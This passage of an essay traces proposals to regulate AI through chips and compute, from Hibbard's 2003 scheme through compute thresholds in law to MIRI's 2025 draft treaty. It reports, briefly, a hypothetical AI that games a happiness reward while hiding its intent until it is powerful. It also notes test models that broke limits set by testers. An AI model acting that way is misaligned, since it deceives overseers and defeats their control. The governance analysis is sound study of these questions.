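Moravec objected that a small team of ten researchers could not do enough trial and error. AI agents can supply many more ideas to try, but somebody still has to test them. Epoch AI notes that many improvements look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones, so a team with plenty of ideas could still run short of the hardware to test them at scale.

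If agents took over the research, they might also find savings far faster than people have. Epoch AI's review is skeptical of this, largely because large experiments need so much compute, but still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency within a year. With a saving that large, a single H100 could train a model to match GPT-4 in about six days.

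## Regulating AI through its hardware, from 2003 to 2026

In May 2003, Hibbard proposed regulating AI through its hardware, in answer to a challenge from Yudkowsky. The world's fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's Earth Simulator, could do about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, and one H100 chip is now 25 times as fast.

### Two models of AI

The exchange began on 9 May, when Hibbard posted his critique of SIAI. Yudkowsky replied the next day that Hibbard's politics depended on an extremely different model of AI. He listed six beliefs he thought Hibbard held, and rejected them all. Hibbard answered each one on 11 May.

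| Belief that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term", because intelligence includes understanding long-term effects |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Power also depends on efficient algorithms, which powerful organisations will obtain |
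| No AI will improve itself rapidly, and there will be no "first" AI | He did not know where Yudkowsky had got this, since his own book discussed how AIs would evolve |
| Giving an AI a reliable morality is easy | He had never said that building a safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | The public expects them to do so for nuclear power |
| Officials can identify design choices on which developers' interests conflict with society's | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

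Yudkowsky thought conflicts of interest were a distraction. Few people want to destroy the world, he wrote, so the danger came from people who would do it by accident. He could imagine rules so simple that a researcher who did not understand intelligence could follow them and be safe, but he could not write them and thought they might be impossible.

His one concession was that he might treat the matter as "ordinary politics" if powerful organisations owned AIs that had large social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves. Most AI law now in force, such as Europe's rules on recruitment and credit scoring, is ordinary politics by that standard.

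AI development since then looks more like the third belief in the table than Yudkowsky expected. Several companies have made similar advances within months of one another, and none has moved far ahead of the rest. But nobody has yet built the self-improving AI he had in mind, so this does not settle the argument. He has been closer to right about the fifth belief, since government testers can observe what a model does but cannot tell from its design whether it is moral.

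### Hibbard's regulation

On 26 May, Yudkowsky asked for one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said every supporter of AI regulation had so far failed to name one.

Hibbard replied on 29 May. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation, security or law enforcement, and expected professionals to refine his ideas. His rule applied to learning machines faster than N, which he put at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It required these machines to start with human happiness as their only goal. Experts in human behaviour would train a second program to recognise signs of happiness, and the machine would use that program's output as feedback on its performance.

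He chose N high enough to exempt applications such as weather forecasting, and low enough to exclude intelligence significantly greater than a human's. He offered two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above N. It would have several competing designs and enough money to draw talented designers away from outlaw projects. In the looser version, private projects could obtain licences, and inspectors would work inside their design teams. In both versions, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee design reviews.

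Hibbard proposed using hardware to catch projects that ignored the rule. "Computing chips are widely available, but chip factories aren't," he wrote. An industry group was already planning to build copyright protection into chips. Hibbard opposed that plan, but thought factories could use something similar to detect illegal AI. Every chip above a certain speed would contain a mechanism to detect when it was working in a large cluster on a single problem. The chip would then stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate.

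He set the speed at N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000:

10¹⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 10¹² operations per second

10¹⁵ ÷ 10,000 = 10¹¹ operations per second

The government could also ban open sales of chips above this speed and supply them only to certified server centres. Hibbard thought that 10¹² operations a second would be enough for the pictures and sound people needed to process locally, and that most other computing was already moving to central sites. Treaties would forbid the military use of learning machines above N and set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

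He thought machine intelligence would almost certainly appear first in a facility like the Earth Simulator's, which the authorities could detect by its resources and staff. They would need to enforce regulation only until the Singularity, when safe AIs would take over.

Hibbard listed some "wild cards" that could defeat the plan. In one, Saddam Hussein buys a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hires brilliant AI designers to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan. Each console could do about 6 × 10⁹ operations a second, far below the speed at which a chip would need a detector. A million of them would reach 6 × 10¹⁵, six times N, if anybody could make them work together. A project could therefore escape the detectors by using enough slow chips. Hibbard answered only that no plan could meet every contingency.

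### Happiness as a legal requirement

Hibbard had provided the detail demanded. Whether his regulation would make the Singularity safer depended on the goal it required, and Yudkowsky attacked that goal the same day.

Yudkowsky told Hibbard that an AI could satisfy the rule by drugging everyone, or by replacing people with quintillions of tiny mannequins that looked happy. The AI would appear safe as long as it lacked the power to do this or expected to lose the fight, so an inspector would have no warning. He also told Hibbard that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand "how little it knows". He added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design.

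Hibbard replied on 30 May that a truly intelligent AI would develop a model of the world in which happiness meant family, freedom, friends and useful work. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He argued that prohibiting designs like his, which learn from rewards, would ensure safety only "by eliminating intelligence".

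Three years later they had the same argument about Yudkowsky's example of a galaxy filled with tiny smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky was imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Hibbard's reply shows that a clever AI would understand what people mean by happiness, but not that it would pursue it. If the program that scores the AI gives a high mark to a mannequin, the AI can understand the difference between a mannequin and a happy person and still make mannequins. Models in the British government's hacking tests behaved a little like this when they broke limits the testers had set.

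Yudkowsky therefore had the stronger argument on this point, and Hibbard later published his own correction. But the enforcement scheme does not depend on that goal, because a government could use the same factories and inspectors to enforce a different requirement or a complete ban.

### How the numbers and the chip factories fared

The limits themselves became outdated. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, and a single H100 reached that speed in 2022. Hibbard's rule would now cover anyone who ran a learning program on one such chip, which costs about $30,000.

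The limit on individual chips would have caused trouble much sooner. Hibbard thought chips would stop improving at around 10¹² operations a second, but graphics cards for games passed that speed in 2008. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two such cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition program that did much to start the current boom in neural networks. Hibbard's strictest rules would have required them to work in a certified server centre. He had assumed that graphics and sound would need little computing power, but demand for better game graphics funded the chips that AI developers later adopted.

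A larger N would have postponed these problems, but Hibbard also made the mistake of basing N on the speed of a brain instead of the far greater amount of computation needed to train an AI.

His idea of controlling AI through chip factories has held up much better. Only a few companies can now make the most advanced chips, and most AI computing takes place in large central sites. The detectors do not exist in the form he wanted, so a government that adopted his plan today would have to rely on inspectors at first.

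### Slowing Moore's Law at the factory

Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law*, written around 2012, made a more detailed case for acting through chip factories. Brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software, would need enormous computing power, while an AI designed from scratch might need much less. Slower progress in chips would therefore make emulations less likely to come first. Branwen considered only whether a government could slow this progress. He did not try to prove that doing so was desirable, and warned that slower economic growth would cause deaths.

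Branwen thought it could, because chip-making was so concentrated. A factory had cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and the Taiwanese company TSMC was spending over $9 billion on one in 2012. Twenty manufacturers could make an older generation of chips, but only five could make the newest. He argued that regulation would not scatter the industry into small workshops, because they could never make chips as cheaply as a huge factory.

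He also argued that nobody could hide such a factory. A chip factory may need 60 megawatts of power and miles of pipes for purified water, while a criminal can make methamphetamine in a bathroom. Chip factories are also easily disrupted. In December 2010, a voltage drop lasting less than a tenth of a second interrupted production at a Toshiba memory factory. The factory needed two days to recover fully, and an analyst estimated that world production of that kind of memory fell by 7.5% for the quarter.

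Branwen compared chips with nuclear weapons. He counted only eight nuclear states 67 years after Hiroshima, although many people had expected the bomb to spread widely, and several governments had abandoned their weapons or programmes. He concluded that the most advanced version of a technology is easier to suppress than an old and simple one. That is more useful to a government trying to stop the next generation of chips than to one trying to stop a project that can manage with the previous generation.

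China was the main obstacle. A Chinese chip designer expected his country to match the leading American manufacturers by about 2031, and Branwen thought China was very unlikely to join a Western plan. He wrote that its government depended on economic growth and saw international agreements as tools of a system biased against it. The American export controls of 2022 used the chip industry's chokepoints much as he had suggested, but to preserve an American lead rather than to slow everyone down.

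Branwen found that Anthony Berglas had already proposed a moratorium on faster chips. Berglas accepted the singularitarian premise that a small team of clever programmers anywhere could complete an AI. He therefore wanted to stop chip production, since nobody could make advanced chips in a garage. He later decided that restricting hardware would not work either.

Branwen's approach is less targeted than Hibbard's. Slowing all chips would raise the price of computing for hospitals and phone-makers as well as AI developers, while Hibbard wanted to find the few clusters large enough to be dangerous. Most later proposals have followed Hibbard's approach.

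### Compute thresholds in law

Current laws mostly set thresholds based on the total operations in a training run instead of a machine's speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and New York also use the 10²⁶ threshold in their laws on frontier models.

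Biden's order also set a threshold for computing speed, as Hibbard had proposed, but one 100,000 times as high. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second only had to report it.

A developer running H100s at 40% of their top speed for 90 days would need about 3,200 of them to reach the European threshold and 32,000 to reach the American one. Neither threshold affects ordinary businesses or hobbyists. Developers may cross either threshold, but they then take on extra duties.

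Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at the company Cohere, published a long criticism of compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform older and larger ones, and developers can improve a model after its main training or let it compute for longer when it answers. She thought governments were overestimating how well they could predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

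Later models support her argument. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took slightly more than half the compute of the European threshold and a seventeenth of the American one. Yet the best open models, including Kimi, are only a few months behind the best closed ones. The Commission can still designate a model below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, but it has to find out about the model by some means other than the threshold.

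A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful each year as training becomes more efficient. European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match a model at that threshold with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP by December 2026. If it falls tenfold a year, 10²² FLOP would be enough.

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds for a narrower purpose, as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They thought regulators should use other evidence to decide what developers must do. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. A filter can also tolerate some errors. If the European threshold misses a dangerous model, regulators can add it to the list later, whereas a ban that missed one would have failed.

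### MIRI's draft agreement

Yudkowsky complained in 2003 that people called for regulation without ever naming a specific regulation. In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered a draft moratorium because there had still been "few attempts to draft concrete proposals". By 2025, members of both houses of Congress were asking Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, what specific legislation would help, which was the question he had asked Hibbard. The institute reports this in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares. MIRI replied, much as Hibbard had, that its staff were not policy experts, and then offered a draft.

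MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a fuller version in November 2025, with commentary on the articles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

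The draft sets three limits on training:

| Kind of training run | Limit in FLOP | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 10²⁴ | About 320 | Prohibited above this |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10²³ | About 32 | Prohibited above this |
| Any run | 10²² | About 3 | Needs approval and monitoring above this |

The top limit is below the compute that DeepSeek used for V3. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and partly as a margin in case algorithms improve. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

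A second limit, on hardware, would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals. Using a faster form of arithmetic at half of its top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be very slow. The limit also applies to chips in different places if fast connections join them. It would therefore cover Hussein's consoles, but inspectors would still have to find them.

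Governments would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared sites and register them. They would update the register every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and production would stop wherever they could not do so. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need advance written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They would check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list.

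Much of this is Hibbard's 2003 scheme in greater detail, with licences, inspectors, control of chip factories and the IAEA as a model. Hibbard's automatic detectors are still missing. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that chip mechanisms that could resist government tampering would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since. Hibbard's cap is closer to MIRI's than to the thresholds now in law. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, only 16 times N.

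### Whether the draft could be enforced

Scher and his co-authors think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Someone with about 320 chips, worth roughly $10 million, might therefore break the main limit in three months without being caught.

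That would not gain him much at first, because he could download a better model than the one he trained. He would need 32,000 chips to repeat a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, and inspectors would probably find them. The draft depends on a dangerous AI requiring more chips than a cheat can hide.

Better algorithms would close the gap. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, in about four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. With a tenfold yearly improvement, this will take two years. Scher and his co-authors used the threefold rate, although Scher's own study of catch-up that year produced much higher figures. They feared that without further restrictions even home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they did not want governments to monitor home computers.

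They therefore propose to restrict research as well as hardware. The ban would cover work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could rely on interviews, informers and intelligence gathering. This is the hardest part of the draft to believe, because the American government failed to control cryptographic research even when few people worked on it. Inspectors could look for novel methods in declared training runs, but anyone using banned methods would not declare the run.

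The draft agreement would also fail if a dangerous model already existed when the agreement took effect, because it lets people run old models. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that governments would then need much more invasive controls. In November 2025, they thought the agreement would be enough if governments adopted it immediately, but that delay could make it inadequate.

MIRI also accepts the old argument that banned work moves elsewhere. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI therefore concludes that a ban must be worldwide, with export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join, and stronger measures if those fail.

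Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026, and still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. They suggested starting with transparency and trust-building measures, then adding restrictions as support grows.

### How Yudkowsky's view changed

Yudkowsky still doubted in 2016 that a law could do much. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky began with a long list of economic reforms, which he hoped would earn his government enough goodwill to deal with AI. He would then set up a Manhattan Project on an island, where well-paid researchers could study AGI without publishing work that brought disaster closer.

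This was close to Hibbard's government project, but without the ban on everybody else. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous", so even on the island he would be working to an unknown deadline.

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown in an article for *Time* magazine. He wanted governments to close the large computer clusters, track every graphics chip sold, and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. Governments and armies would get no exceptions, and he said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

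He argued that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. Nobody knew how to make such an AI care about people, and its makers would not get a second attempt if the first failed. He thought that solving the problem could take decades, and that AI was advancing much faster than the research needed to make it safe. These are reasons for wanting a shutdown, but they do not show that one has become easier to enforce. His colleagues at MIRI argue that it has, because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and training a leading model takes thousands of them.

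He and Soares repeated the warning at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They blamed current techniques, in which an AI is grown through training rather than designed by programmers, and the poor understanding that results. They suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Two months later, MIRI's researchers chose a cap of 16, but said it might have to come down to eight.

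Yudkowsky has kept one of his main premises since 2001, when he thought a ban was hopeless because a single success by anyone would defeat it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise begins with the danger if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superhuman AI by present methods. He once used this premise to argue for a race to build a Friendly AI first, but now uses it to argue for stopping everyone because he no longer expects anyone to win that race safely.

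At about the same time, his institute, MIRI, moved from technical research towards policy and communications. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) dates the move to mid-2023. Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, had already asked whether SIAI meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would it enforce a friendly design except through government action? MIRI now seeks government action, but to stop superhuman AI from being built rather than to enforce a design.

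### Where Goertzel stands

Goertzel still opposes a halt. In 2023 he rejected calls for a six-month pause, saying that the language models of the day could not become human-level general intelligences. He now leads SingularityNET, which aims to build AGI on a network that no single company or government controls.

In October 2025 he answered Yudkowsky and Soares in an essay, "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong". He argued that an AI's values depend on how people build and teach it, so a powerful AI need not be indifferent to humans. He wanted many people to take part in that work openly, as he and Pitt had in 2012. MIRI's draft would make such open participation very difficult. A volunteer network with fast enough connections would count as a cluster once it passed the equivalent of 16 H100s, and any training run above 10²² FLOP would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments.
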